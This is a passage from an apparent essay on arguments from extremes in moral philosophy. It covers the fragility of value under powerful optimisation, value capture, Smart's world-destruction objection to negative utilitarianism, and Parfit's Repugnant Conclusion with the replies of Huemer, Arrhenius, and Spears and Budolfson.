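That restatement is sensible, and Armstrong could accept most of it. His point was that the two goals fit the same proxy equally well in ordinary conditions, so our expectation of the bad outcome must come from something we know about human values. Most likely, this is that people need several different things at once, and that more of one is poor compensation for losing another. A defender who says that *any* value would turn out horribly is relying on this knowledge, so he can't also say that there is no fact about what people want.

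Armstrong's more natural example is a utilitarian who wants to raise total or average well-being and uses "do the best for the worst off" as a proxy. Making the worst-off person better and better off must eventually raise the average, because everyone else is at least as well off as that person. One reader doubted that this always works, since giving the worst off the last bit of priority might leave everyone else much worse off. Armstrong and the reader can both be right, because the average can fall before it rises.

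### Small differences between people

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that human value is fragile. A very powerful machine with nearly all our values but not our dislike of boredom might fill the future with one perfect experience repeated forever. If it instead lacked our concern for contact with reality, it might put everyone in experience machines. He thinks either future would be worth almost nothing.

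The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out the reasoning behind this, which is a case of extremal failure, in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. An extremely powerful optimiser with slightly wrong values searches so far beyond familiar conditions that the world it picks is no better by the right values than one chosen at random. When the employer's unreliable test failed in this way, the employer still got average applicants. But an average arrangement of matter is something like dust, so the same failure would be catastrophic for the universe.

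Carlsmith then asks why this should apply only to machines. Some of his friends would be happy with endless repeated bliss or life in an experience machine. If small differences in values become enormous under strong optimisation, then from Yudkowsky's point of view these friends are as dangerous as a machine that turns the galaxy into paperclips. The surveys suggest such people are common, since 42% of the Americans in Weijers's 2018 study said the machine would be best for them.

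The same reasoning applies to you as well as to other people. Two hedonists may have slightly different ideas of the best pleasure, and your own values may shift a little after you read a book, fall in love or have indigestion. Taken to its limit, the argument implies that you should trust nobody with the future except yourself at this moment. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion but uses it to question the assumptions behind it, so his essay is itself an argument from extremes.

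One reply is that people would come to agree if they all reflected long enough. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient factual claim that nobody has yet defended, and if there is no moral truth to guide reflection, it is hard to see why everyone should agree. Another reply is that people's selfish desires are eventually satisfied. Someone with a good house and a healthy family may not want a billion more houses, and could leave most of the universe to others. This seems plausible for many people, but Carlsmith asks why designers couldn't then give a machine desires that can be satisfied too.

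Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, has pointed out that Yudkowsky's examples remove a whole value, such as boredom or consciousness, while people may differ from one another in less destructive ways. Carlsmith himself believes that a great many humans would do far better than a paperclip machine. He also distrusts testing a person's values by asking how good the universe would be if those values completely controlled it, because hardly anyone would pass.

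That doubt also applies to arguments from extremes. If we imagine any stranger as the optimiser of everything, we'll probably dislike the result, but we'd learn only that his values differ from ours, which we already knew. We learn more when his values look worse than those of other people given the same power.

### Value capture

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that a simple description of a person's values can change them, whereas the discussion so far has treated them as fixed. In what he calls value capture, a person with rich values that are hard to put into words enters a setting that offers a simplified version, usually a number, and comes to care about that instead. Someone might buy a step counter to get healthier and end up caring about the steps, or go to university to learn and leave caring about grades. Nguyen published a paper on the idea in 2024, and in his 2026 book,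 *The Score*, he asks why keeping score is so enjoyable in games and so often deadening in institutions. One difference is that players can stop caring about winning when the game ends, but employees are subject to the metric every day.

This differs from the failure Goodhart described. The central bankers of the 1970s still wanted low inflation, so they could see that their monetary targets had failed. After value capture, the person no longer wants what the number stood for, or wants it much less, so he has little reason to notice that anything has gone wrong.

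It also makes it harder to interpret someone's acceptance of an extreme conclusion. If the man with the step counter says he would walk until his knees gave out to beat his record, he may be reporting his values accurately. But a year earlier he would have found the question absurd, because he wanted the steps partly for the sake of his knees. The critic can learn more by asking why he bought the counter and whether he is glad that he has changed. The same is true of a young man who joins a movement because he likes new technology and hopes it will cure diseases. After repeating for two years that growth is the measure of everything, he says he wouldn't mind a future with no people in it.

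## Minimising suffering and the argument from world destruction

Negative utilitarianism holds that the right act is whichever one leaves the least suffering, and that happiness counts only if it prevents suffering. Since the 1950s, philosophers have objected that the surest way to reduce suffering to zero is to leave nobody alive who could suffer. The objection takes minimising suffering to its limit, as critics of hedonism do with maximising happiness. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, traces it to the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius, who raised it in 1955 against a theory of his own. It became famous through an English-language reply to Karl Popper, who had proposed a milder view.

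### What Popper proposed

Popper wrote *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) during the Second World War to attack the ideas he blamed for totalitarian government. His remarks about suffering are in the endnotes, one of which lists the three principles he thought most important in a humane ethics. People should tolerate everyone who isn't intolerant, they should fight tyranny, and they should replace the utilitarian formula "maximize happiness" with "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all". He says the new formula could be one of the fundamental principles of public policy, though "admittedly not the only one".

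His main reason is that a person in pain makes a direct appeal for help, while there is no similar call to make a contented man happier. He also had political reasons. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he thought people could agree about miseries such as poverty and war more easily than about what would make them happy. He also feared that a government trying to make everyone happy would force its own idea of happiness on them. He wrote that "maximize happiness" seemed likely to produce a benevolent dictatorship, an objection that is itself close to an argument from extremes.

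Popper was therefore offering governments a rule alongside two other principles, not a complete ethics. He called happiness less urgent than suffering, which doesn't make it worthless. In another passage, quoted on the web page *Karl Popper and Negative Utilitarianism*, he says governments should fight avoidable misery and leave increasing happiness mainly to private initiative.

A second note is harder to reconcile with this. In it, Popper writes that, morally speaking, "pain cannot be outweighed by pleasure", least of all when the pain and the pleasure belong to different people. He states this as a claim about morality in general and sets no limit on it. Taken literally, it means that a world with a single toothache is worse than an empty one, however happy everybody is. Popper never draws that conclusion, and the rest of the note is about relieving misery and sharing unavoidable hardship,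 such as hunger during a food shortage, as equally as possible.

### Smart's ruler

Ninian (R. N.) Smart, later a leading scholar of religion, made the reply in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), a two-page note in the journal *Mind*. He seems to have named the view, although some reference works credit Popper. People sometimes attribute the note to Smart's brother J. J. C. Smart, a prominent defender of ordinary utilitarianism, who published a paper with the same title in 1989.

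Written out, the argument is:

1. The right act is the one that leaves the least avoidable suffering.
2. A ruler has a weapon that would kill every human being instantly and painlessly.
3. If he doesn't use it, some people are bound to suffer before they die naturally.
4. So using the weapon would leave less suffering, and the ruler has a duty to use it.
5. Using the weapon would be wicked.
6. So premise 1 is false.

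Suppose that humanity's future would contain 100 units of happiness and 10 units of suffering, and that the weapon would reduce both to 0. A total utilitarian subtracts the suffering from the happiness, compares 90 with 0, and doesn't fire the weapon. A negative utilitarian counts only the suffering, compares 10 with 0, and fires it. He would do the same if the future contained 100 million units of happiness.

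Smart also applies the theory to ordinary killing. By the same reasoning, a painless murder benefits the victim because it spares him years of toothache and illness. His family might grieve, and society might collapse if murder were common, but Smart suggests that the state could control killing by issuing licences.

These smaller cases weaken any defence based on Goodhart's law, such as the claim that every aim looks bad when a ruler with a doomsday weapon pursues it. Negative utilitarianism also seems to give the wrong answer about the secret, painless murder of one lonely man, which requires no fantastic power. If so, the ruler's weapon only makes an existing fault easier to see.

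Smart knew that Popper had two other principles, and that a man who destroyed the world might count as intolerant or tyrannical. He first answers that we should resist tyranny because it leads to misery in the long run, which couldn't happen if the world were destroyed. Popper lends this a little support by describing the fight against tyranny as a way to safeguard the other principles. Second, Smart argues that even if tolerance and freedom from tyranny matter independently, anyone who took the suffering principle seriously would let it override them.

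That second answer is weak against Popper, who listed tolerance alongside the reduction of suffering and never ranked it lower. Smart added the ranking himself, just as the critic of the school added the words "as far as it can". Smart's argument is a serious objection to anyone who holds premise 1, but Popper probably didn't.

### What each defence concedes

Popper thought governments should change one institution at a time, watch what happened and correct their mistakes. He could therefore object to destroying humanity because nobody could correct it. The simplest defence, that he was advising governments, isn't enough by itself, because Smart's character is a ruler and destroying the world would be a government policy. The less violent extreme of ending suffering throughout the living world also causes trouble for Popper. *Karl Popper and Negative Utilitarianism* points out that this would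 take a global programme of bioengineering, the kind of grand plan he distrusted.

Anyone who uses this defence gives up the claim that less suffering always makes an outcome better. Minimising suffering becomes a safe and clear target for governments, so it is partly a proxy, and Popper could fairly say that proxies fail in extreme cases. J. J. C. Smart (1989), in *Negative utilitarianism*, was happy to accept the principle on those terms. He treated the priority of relieving suffering as a rule of thumb for public policy, which a total utilitarian can follow because relieving misery often does more good than making happy people happier.

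Other defenders still give suffering priority as a claim about value, but they also give happiness some weight. If each unit of suffering counts w times as much as a unit of happiness, the future in the example is worth 100 − 10w, and an empty world is worth 0. If w is 2, the future is worth 80 and the ruler should not fire the weapon. If w is 20, the future is worth −100 and he should fire it. The two options are equal when w is 10, which is the ratio of happiness to suffering in the example.

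Using this defence means accepting that enough happiness can make up for suffering, and that destroying the world would be right if the future were bad enough. Total utilitarianism, the case where w is 1, also has the second implication. Some philosophers accept that happiness can make up for a headache but deny that any amount could make up for the worst suffering, such as prolonged torture. Their view leads to the same conclusion about destroying the world as strict negative utilitarianism whenever the future would contain some torture, as any realistic future would.

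A negative utilitarian can also argue that actually trying to destroy the world would make things worse. David Pearce, who wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering, says that even planning to end all sentient life would inevitably cause distress. The attempt might also fail. Suppose the world now contains 10 units of suffering, success would leave none, and failure would leave a ruined world with 50. If the chance of success is p, the expected suffering after an attempt is 50 × (1 − p), which is less than 10 only when p is above 0.8.

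Knutsson thinks ending suffering this way would be very hard. Nuclear war probably wouldn't kill everyone, and germs would be extremely hard to use. If only humans died, there would be room for more wild animals, many of which starve or die young, and nobody would be left to help them. Even if all animals died, life could evolve again. J. J. C. Smart's answer to this last point was that there would still be hundreds of millions of years without pain.

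These are good reasons for a negative utilitarian not to try. But they don't apply to Smart's example, which stipulates a weapon that can destroy the world painlessly and reliably, so the theory still implies that using it would be right. Another reply is that people do more good in the long run if they train themselves never to consider mass murder. That is sensible advice about character, but by the theory's own standard the killing would still be right in the circumstances Smart describes.

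Some defenders add a second principle. Socrethics, a website on the ethics of suffering, describes philosophers who treat human rights as a limit on any attempt to improve the world. Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, revises the theory to count the frustration of two needs, not to suffer and not to have one's autonomy dwarfed. When reducing frustration for some people would increase it for others, Häyry postpones the verdict until there is a fuller ethical analysis. Either change can stop the ruler from simply firing the weapon. But anyone who makes either change accepts that we can't judge an act only by how much suffering it leaves, which is what Smart set out to prove.

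Finally, a negative utilitarian can accept the argument's conclusion. Knutsson argues that destroying the world would be less of a loss than people suppose, because most sentient beings have terrible lives. He cites two experts who rated the lives of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. They rated the lives of caged hens −8 and −7, but one rated the lives of chickens raised for meat 3 and the other −8. This disagreement shows how uncertain any estimate of total welfare is.

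He also doubts that happiness exists in the sense total utilitarians need. He says he has never had an experience that was better than neutral, and has mainly felt relief at supposedly great moments. If this is true of everyone, the happiness in the example should be 0 instead of 100. Even a total utilitarian would then value the future at −10 and prefer an empty world, so the two theories would no longer disagree about the ruler.

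Most people would say that they do have good experiences. Knutsson replies that they may simply be using a different label for the same experiences. Even if they are, this does little to justify killing them. Killing a woman who loves her life and wants it to continue would take away what she loves about it, and she wouldn't object any less if a philosopher classified her feelings as neutral. Knutsson can hold his view consistently, but he can't expect it to persuade anyone who is surer of step 5 than of his account of pleasure.

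### Killing everyone and replacing them

Many people who bring up Smart's ruler are total utilitarians or hold a similar view. Knutsson's main argument, which doesn't depend on his view of pleasure, is that their views have the same problem. The philosopher Dale Jamieson described it in 1984. If only the sum of well-being matters, a utilitarian can't object to someone who painlessly kills everybody alive and replaces them with equally happy people.

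In Knutsson's version, the new population has slightly *more* well-being, so killing everyone becomes a duty. The replacements might be genetically modified animals, brains in vats or conscious machines. The example below adds a replacement population to the earlier numbers.

| Future | Happiness | Suffering | Net total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The present population lives on | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| The ruler kills everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
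| The ruler kills everyone and replaces them | 111 | 20 | 91 |

The total utilitarian has to kill everyone and replace them for a gain of 1. The negative utilitarian ranks the replacement last because it doubles the suffering, but he still prefers the empty world to the present one. His objection depends on how much suffering is included in the net total of 91. If the new population had 91 units of happiness and no suffering, both utilitarians would prefer it to the people alive now.

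J. J. C. Smart claimed that an ordinary utilitarian would destroy the world only if he believed, like Schopenhauer, that life contains more misery than happiness. Replacement shows that Smart was mistaken, because the present population in the table is doing well and the theory still requires someone to kill them.

Negative and total utilitarianism also differ in what they require in a paradise. If a million happy people would have one mild headache between them, negative utilitarianism requires killing them all, and total utilitarianism doesn't. If they would have no suffering at all, total utilitarianism requires killing them when slightly happier replacements are available. Negative utilitarianism doesn't require killing them, but by Knutsson's definition it permits killing them painlessly, because there is no suffering whether they live or die.

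Knutsson finds the total utilitarian's conclusion more objectionable. People accept some killing that prevents harm, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots a man who is about to murder someone, but hardly anyone accepts killing to create additional happy beings. This difference is real, but it helps negative utilitarianism less than he suggests. Most of the ruler's victims are neither suffering badly, like the animal, nor threatening other people, like the man. And in the paradise with one headache, the killing prevents only a trivial harm.

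A total utilitarian could say that replacement at least leaves a world full of good lives. The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö has written warmly of humans stepping down in favour of wiser and happier successors, and imagines a night sky in which every point of light is a blissful robot. But Knutsson notes that Tännsjö may have been thinking of a peaceful, gradual replacement. Many people would find that easier to accept because nobody gets killed, so their reaction to it is weak evidence of what they would think of the version in the table.

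Knutsson isn't convinced that total utilitarians are safer in practice, even though replacing everyone sounds harder than killing them. He thinks the technology most likely to cause human extinction is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with at least human ability across a wide range of tasks. Such a system might spread into space and create vast numbers of sentient beings. A negative utilitarian should dread this because it could enormously increase suffering, while a total utilitarian who trusted the system's values might welcome it. Knutsson thinks, however, that a careful and peaceful approach would probably serve the total utilitarian's aims better.

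One of Knutsson's stranger arguments applies equally to both theories. If the universe contains many agents who reason as the ruler does, his decision to kill is evidence that others elsewhere are doing things he would hate, and those things could outweigh whatever he gains on Earth. Overall, Knutsson judges that killing everyone is about equally likely to become the best option under either theory. Nobody can check this estimate, but it puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that one theory is clearly safer.

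### Whether the fault lies in maximising

Knutsson claims only that total utilitarians can't use Smart's ruler as a reason to prefer their own theory. Someone who thinks it is wrong to kill innocent people, whatever the effect on total happiness or suffering, can accept both the original argument and the parallel, and reject both negative and total utilitarianism. The parallel therefore defends negative utilitarianism only against theories that have the same weakness.

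According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson accepted this comparison in a 2022 draft. He granted that objections which apply to both negative and classical utilitarianism give little reason to choose between them, so he looked for new counterexamples that would count only against negative utilitarianism. The reply argues that his new cases also have counterparts, and that these are worse for classical utilitarianism.

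Two theories with very different values both imply that someone should kill everyone, so the cause may be something they share. Knutsson mentions a third theory that values beauty as well as well-being and treats courage as a virtue. Someone who holds this theory and tries to maximise the sum of beauty and well-being should also kill everyone if their replacements would be happier and live in a more beautiful world, provided he can do it courageously. Having several values, as Leahy did when he debated Verdon, does little to prevent this conclusion if someone adds them all into one total and tries to maximise it.

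Maximising is therefore an obvious possible cause of the problem, and we can test this by removing it. Suppose a negative utilitarian counts any act as right if it leaves no more than 15 units of suffering. The ruler may leave the weapon alone, because humanity's future contains only 10, but he may also fire it, which leaves 0. Similarly, a total utilitarian who accepts any total above 80 may either spare the present population or replace it. Giving up maximisation removes the duty to kill everyone but still permits it, and most people who object to the ruler think he has no right to use the weapon at all.

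If both theories instead keep maximising or minimising but forbid killing people without their consent, destroying the world and replacing its population both become wrong. Most of the fault in these cases therefore lies in judging acts only by the totals they produce, whatever happens to particular people. Maximising makes this worse because it turns a permission into a duty, even for a gain as small as 1.

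But a ban on killing doesn't change how a negative utilitarian ranks the outcomes. Suppose an asteroid is about to kill everyone painlessly, and the ruler can deflect it by pressing a button. If he does nothing, he hasn't killed anyone, at least as most people use the word, so the ban doesn't apply. An empty world still has 0 units of suffering and the present one has 10, so under the theory he shouldn't press the button. A total utilitarian would press it, unless he expected a happier species to evolve afterwards. Knutsson's paper is about killing, and he mostly sets aside the more general complaint that negative utilitarianism gives suffering too much weight. For a total utilitarian who wants to press that complaint, the asteroid is a better example than the weapon.

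## The Repugnant Conclusion and theories that all have absurd extremes

A total utilitarian would deflect the asteroid because a world of mostly happy people contains more well-being than an empty one. By the same reasoning, he must also accept that enough extra people can make up for everyone being less happy. The British philosopher Derek Parfit took this idea to its limit in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared at least ten billion people who all have excellent lives with a much larger population whose lives are "barely worth living". Total utilitarianism implies that the second population is better if it is large enough, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion.

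We can score a life's well-being at 0 if it is neither good nor bad for the person living it, 1 if it is barely worth living, and 100 if it is excellent. Ten billion people at 100 have a total of 1 trillion, so more than 1 trillion people at 1 have a greater total. If a life at 1 still sounds too pleasant, the larger population can be at 0.01 instead, and it then needs more than 100 trillion people.

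As an argument against total utilitarianism, it goes like this:

1. One population is better than another whenever it has more total well-being.
2. A population of 1.1 trillion people at 1 has more total well-being than 10 billion people at 100.
3. So the population of 1.1 trillion is better.
4. It isn't better.
5. So premise 1 is false.

Premise 2 is arithmetic, and a total utilitarian can't dismiss premise 1 as a loose wording of his view or a proxy for it. A ban on killing would have stopped Smart's ruler, but it doesn't help here because nobody in Parfit's example kills anyone. That leaves only step 4 to dispute. *Reasons and Persons* also contains an argument that makes step 4 hard to defend, even for people who have never found total utilitarianism appealing.

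### The mere addition argument

World A has 10 billion people, each at a welfare level of 100. World A+ has the same people, just as happy, plus another 10 billion at 50. The additional people have good lives and take nothing from anyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion*, it is reasonable to consider A+ better than A, or at least no worse, because adding people with worthwhile lives does not harm the outcome.

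In B, the same 20 billion people as in A+ all have 80. Half of them are 20 units worse off than in A+, but the other half are 30 units better off. The average has risen from 75 to 80 and everyone is equal, so B seems better than A+. It seems to follow that B is no worse than A.

The second round adds 20 billion people at 40 and levels everyone to 64. Later rounds continue in the same proportions, and after 21 rounds there are about 21 quadrillion people at 0.92. If no round made things worse, this enormous, drab world is no worse than the one we started with.

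Parfit suggested that A+ might be "not worse" than A without being better or equally good, because the two can't be compared precisely. Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, rules out this possibility by making the original people slightly better off when the newcomers arrive. Here is his version, with the populations multiplied by 10,000 to match the figures above.

| World | Who is in it | Total well-being | Average |
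|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion people at 100 | 1 trillion | 100 |
| A+ | The same people at 101, plus 990 billion at 1 | 2 trillion | 2 |
| Z | The same 1 trillion people as in A+, all at 3 | 3 trillion | 3 |

A+ is better than A because everyone in A gains and the new people have lives worth living. Z is better than A+ because the same people have more well-being in total and on average, and share it equally. If Z is better than A+ and A+ is better than A, then Z is better than A.

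The argument needs only a principle about harmless additions, a principle about equality, and transitivity, the rule that if one world is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third. None of these assumes that total well-being measures how good a world is, yet together they lead almost all the way to total utilitarianism. By choosing the right A+, Huemer can show that any perfectly equal Z with even a slightly higher total than A is better than A.

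An opponent has to reject one of the three. An average utilitarian, who ranks populations by their average well-being, rejects the first, because the average falls from 100 to 2 when the newcomers arrive. He then has to explain what is wrong with A+ when everybody in it would rather live there than in A. Rejecting transitivity is also awkward, because someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up with what he started with and less money.

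### What Arrhenius's theorems prove

The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius set out to show that no theory can avoid the Repugnant Conclusion without having some other serious fault. In each of his theorems, he lists several conditions that a good ranking of populations should meet and proves that no ranking meets them all. *One more axiological impossibility theorem* (Arrhenius, 2009) uses five conditions.

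| Condition | Roughly what it requires | A theory that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian Dominance | If two populations are the same size, one is perfectly equal, and everyone in it is better off than anyone in the other, it is better | Hardly any |
| General Non-Extreme Priority | A tiny gain for one person can't justify reducing a great many others from excellent lives to barely good ones | Maximin, which looks only at the worst-off person |
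| Non-Elitism | Larger gains for enough worse-off people can make up for a small loss to a better-off person | Theories that refuse to trade away the best things in life |
| Weak Non-Sadism | Some number of terrible lives is so bad that adding them is never better than adding good lives, however many | Average utilitarianism |
| Weak Quality Addition | Adding enough excellent lives is at least as good as adding certain terrible lives plus any number of barely good ones | Total utilitarianism |

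The last condition is weaker than a ban on the Repugnant Conclusion because it rules out only the Very Repugnant Conclusion, in which the huge population also includes many people who suffer terribly. Someone who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion may still want to avoid the Very Repugnant one.

The theorems apply even to theories nobody has invented yet. They prove that a set of attractive judgments can't all be true, but not that the Repugnant Conclusion is true. As with Rescher's chain of implications, they don't show which judgment to reject. Dropping one condition may not remove the contradiction, because Arrhenius proved several theorems with different conditions. *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* compares six of them in a table, and the only condition they all share is Egalitarian Dominance, which almost nobody wants to drop.

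### Huemer's case for accepting it

Huemer thinks we should give up the judgment Parfit started from. He accepts that a terrible conclusion sometimes gives us good reason to reject an argument, even if we can't find the mistake. For example, we know that things move, even though Zeno's paradoxes seem to prove that they don't. But he thinks an intuition deserves less trust when it conflicts with other firm intuitions, when several independent arguments count against it, when nothing else supports it, and when we can explain how people might have come to hold it by mistake.

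Huemer offers four such explanations. First, when we compare A with Z, we may imagine living in each, and anyone would rather live in A. Second, we can't picture the difference between a billion people and a trillion. Third, we are bad at seeing how small amounts add up. If a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick were folded 50 times, Huemer expects most people to guess that it would be less than a hundred feet thick, but the answer is about 18 million miles. Fourth, we may mistake a slightly good life for a bad one, because real lives mix many goods and evils that are hard to weigh.

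The point about large numbers is a good one, because the steps of the mere addition argument still look right when we test them on a village of twenty people, whereas the Repugnant Conclusion can't be tested without enormous populations. However, the last explanation also weakens the case for Huemer's first step. That step depends on the 990 billion newcomers in A+ being glad to be there, and we should be less sure that they are if we can't tell a life at 1 from a life at −1.

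Huemer also argues that people are biased towards those who already exist. In his example, Jon and Mary ask a friend whether to have a third child, who would have a good life but make the two of them slightly worse off. It sounds acceptable for the friend to advise against it. But if they have the child, Sally, it would sound appalling for him to say at a family dinner twenty years later that it would have been better if she had never been born, even though he is judging the same facts. Politeness and her parents' love for her probably explain some of the difference, but many people would disagree with the friend even in private.

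### Repugnant conclusions for the rivals

The economist Dean Spears and the philosopher Mark Budolfson argue in *Repugnant conclusions* (2021) that average utilitarianism does not avoid Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, although textbooks usually present it as doing so. Formal definitions of the conclusion compare two worlds with nobody in common, but in any real choice, the people who lived in the past are part of both outcomes. Under Spears and Budolfson's broader definition, a theory implies the Repugnant Conclusion if, for any number of excellent lives, there is *some* background population to which adding enough barely good lives would be better than adding the excellent ones. The background people live the same lives either way.

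One of their examples has a background population of 10 people in misery, each with a welfare of −10. We can add either 10 people with a welfare of 9 each or 10,000 people with a welfare of 0.000001 each.

| Choice | Average well-being | Total well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Add 10 people at 9 | −0.5 | −10 |
| Add 10,000 people at 0.000001 | About −0.01 | −99.99 |

The average utilitarian adds the 10,000 barely good lives because they raise the average more, while the total utilitarian adds the 10 very good ones. So average utilitarianism gives the repugnant answer in a case where total utilitarianism doesn't.

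The background population doesn't have to contain any misery. Suppose 10 trillion people will exist at welfare level 0.5 whatever we do. Adding Parfit's 10 billion people at 100 raises the average to about 0.6, while adding 10 trillion people at 1 raises it to 0.75. If we also added 10 billion people at −100 to the second group, the average would still be about 0.7. The average utilitarian would therefore choose 10 trillion barely good lives and 10 billion lives of torment over 10 billion excellent lives, which is the Very Repugnant Conclusion.

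This example also shows how the general proof works. Spears and Budolfson assume that a small group within a vast population can't make much difference to how well off a theory rates the whole population. They call this assumption Aggregation. They choose a background population so large that the excellent lives make little difference, with everyone in it slightly worse off than people with barely good lives. Then they add so many barely good lives that the background and any tormented people make little difference either. The resulting population is larger and, in effect, better off than the alternative. Any theory that satisfies Aggregation and ranks larger, happier populations higher, at least when everyone in them is equally well off, must rank it as better.

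Critical-level utilitarianism avoids this proof. On this theory, a life improves the world only if its well-being is above some positive level, such as 10, and that level is subtracted from everyone's well-being before adding up. A life at 1 then counts as −9, so no number of such lives can make a world better than world A. But ten billion people at −100 count as −1.1 trillion, and so do about 122 billion people at 1. With any more people at 1, the theory ranks the world of torment above the world of people who are glad to be alive. Huemer considers this much less plausible than the Repugnant Conclusion, and it is hard to disagree.

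To include critical-level theories, Spears and Budolfson widen their definition again to cover tiny benefits to people who exist anyway, at most one per person. Creating 10 billion people at −100 instead of 10 billion at 100 lowers total welfare by 2 trillion units. If slightly more than 2 quadrillion existing people each gain a thousandth of a unit in exchange, a critical-level utilitarian must call the result an improvement. Even maximin ranks creating the tormented people higher if someone in the background is worse off than all of them and his life gets slightly better as a result. Spears and Budolfson know of no ranking defended in population economics that avoids this extended form.

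Each widening brings in more theories, but it also moves further from what Parfit asked people to imagine. In his original case, choosing A produces a world where everyone flourishes. With 10 trillion people at 0.5 in the background, almost everyone has a poor life whichever group we add, so someone who cares about what the whole world is like may find the average utilitarian's choice less shocking. Spears and Budolfson reply that people in a distant time or place have nothing to do with whether the lives we create are worth choosing. Average utilitarians can defend their choice only by insisting that such people do matter to it, even the ancient Egyptians. Parfit used a similar thought against average utilitarianism, writing that "research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to our decision whether to have children".

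### The 2021 statement

In 2021, Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, a group of 29 philosophers and economists, published the joint statement *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* in the journal *Utilitas*. They agreed that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. They saw no reason to doubt that ethics makes sense just because many plausible principles imply the conclusion. They also agreed that a theory's other features matter and may be decisive.

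They claimed only that a theory doesn't *have* to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. They didn't claim that the conclusion is true, or even meaningful, and they didn't endorse total utilitarianism or any population policy. They also took no position on whether avoiding the conclusion counts in a theory's favour.

They agree for different reasons. Some distrust the intuition, as Huemer does, and others take the impossibility theorems as evidence for the Repugnant Conclusion. Some think that what a theory recommends in realistic cases matters more than what it implies about impossible ones. Others doubt that "a life worth living" has a clear enough meaning, or think that if the two populations contain different people, nobody in the larger one is worse off than they could have been. Each accepts at least one of these arguments, and some reject others.

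The statement also quotes Parfit, who in a 2017 paper described his earlier reasoning as a mistake. "We cannot justifiably reject strong arguments merely by claiming that their conclusions are implausible," he wrote. He still hoped to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

The 29 signatories weren't a random sample of the field, and they included Spears, Budolfson and several long-standing defenders of the conclusion, so their agreement doesn't show what the field as a whole thinks. Some readers of the online announcement, *Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is not necessary*, questioned whether a joint declaration was worth much. Research on avoiding the conclusion also continued. *Revisiting variable-value population principles* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2021) still describes avoiding it as one of two "well-established desiderata". Cato had signed the statement, but the two positions are consistent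 because a feature can be desirable without being required.

### Whether a shared cost counts

In *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology or for Public Policy?*, Budolfson and Spears (2022) go further than the joint statement and argue that the Repugnant Conclusion counts against no theory, because no plausible theory avoids it. Leahy's critic said much the same about arguments from extremes in general, but he relied on Goodhart's law and two parodies. Spears and Budolfson have a proof that covers a large, well-defined class of theories and doesn't require anyone's value to be a proxy.

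If every theory on the list has the same fault, that fault alone can't justify rejecting one and keeping the others. Knutsson used this reasoning to argue that total utilitarians can't use Smart's ruler to defend their own theory. But the fault can still count more against one theory than another, because one may imply far worse repugnant conclusions, or imply them in cases much closer to real life.

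The Center for Reducing Suffering makes this reply for theories that aim only to reduce what is bad, arguing that they avoid the Very Repugnant Conclusion and that their own conclusions are less repugnant. It points out that total utilitarianism even allows each barely good life to be a "rollercoaster" that includes unbearable suffering, as long as slightly more bliss outweighs it. A strict negative utilitarian would never create tormented people to bring more happy people into existence, but would create them to spare a vast number of others a pinprick each, if that left less suffering overall. Whether this is less repugnant is a matter of judgment, but the question is sensible, and the fact that both theories have a repugnant implication doesn't answer it.

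"What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?" is consistent with all this, because it denies only that the Repugnant Conclusion is enough to rule a theory out. Huemer needs some absurd implications to be worse than others, since he defends total utilitarianism by arguing that every alternative leads to something worse. If the absurd implications shared by all theories simply cancelled out, the objection to total utilitarianism would disappear, but so would his argument for it.

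Another response is to reject an assumption that all the competing theories share. Cowen (1996), in *Learning from the Repugnant Conclusion*, traces the difficulty to consequentialist ethics in general and examines what follows from treating different values as if they could all be exchanged for one another. Parfit preferred to deny that they can. He suggested that losing one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music, makes the world worse even if the change brings people a great net benefit.

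Huemer objects that Haydn is only slightly inferior to Mozart, other composers are only slightly inferior to Haydn, and so on down to Enya, so it is hard to see where an unbridgeable gap could fall. Budolfson and Spears add that a theory with such a gap would give one privileged person an extra minute of opera even if everybody else had to exchange lives of muzak and potatoes for lives of severe intestinal pain. Refusing to trade some values against others therefore also has absurd implications in extreme cases. The economists Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden found a similar dilemma in 2010 for populations of fixed size. Either tiny gains to enough people can outweigh a large loss to a few, or a tiny gain to a few can outweigh large losses to everyone else. They urged caution in criticising any ranking for how it performs in extreme cases.

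The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson went further and denied that one world can be simply better than another. On her view, things are good for someone or good in some respect, and the question of whether Z is better than A has no answer. The theorems don't apply to this view, because they are about rankings that she thinks don't exist. Huemer replies only that he understands the question perfectly well. A government would still have to choose between population policies, but it could do so by asking what it owes to particular people. Knutsson (2024) rejects the idea that population ethics is exceptionally difficult and thinks that largely correct answers have already been published. The theorems challenge that confidence only if he accepts all of their conditions.

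Some of the rivals are also closer to total utilitarianism than they look. Variable-value theories give each extra life less weight as the population grows, which lets them avoid Parfit's original conclusion. In *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, Spears and Stefánsson tested two such theories on plausible assumptions about how many people there will ever be and how well they will live. Under those assumptions, versions that satisfy even a very weak principle about adding good lives are nearly the same as total utilitarianism.

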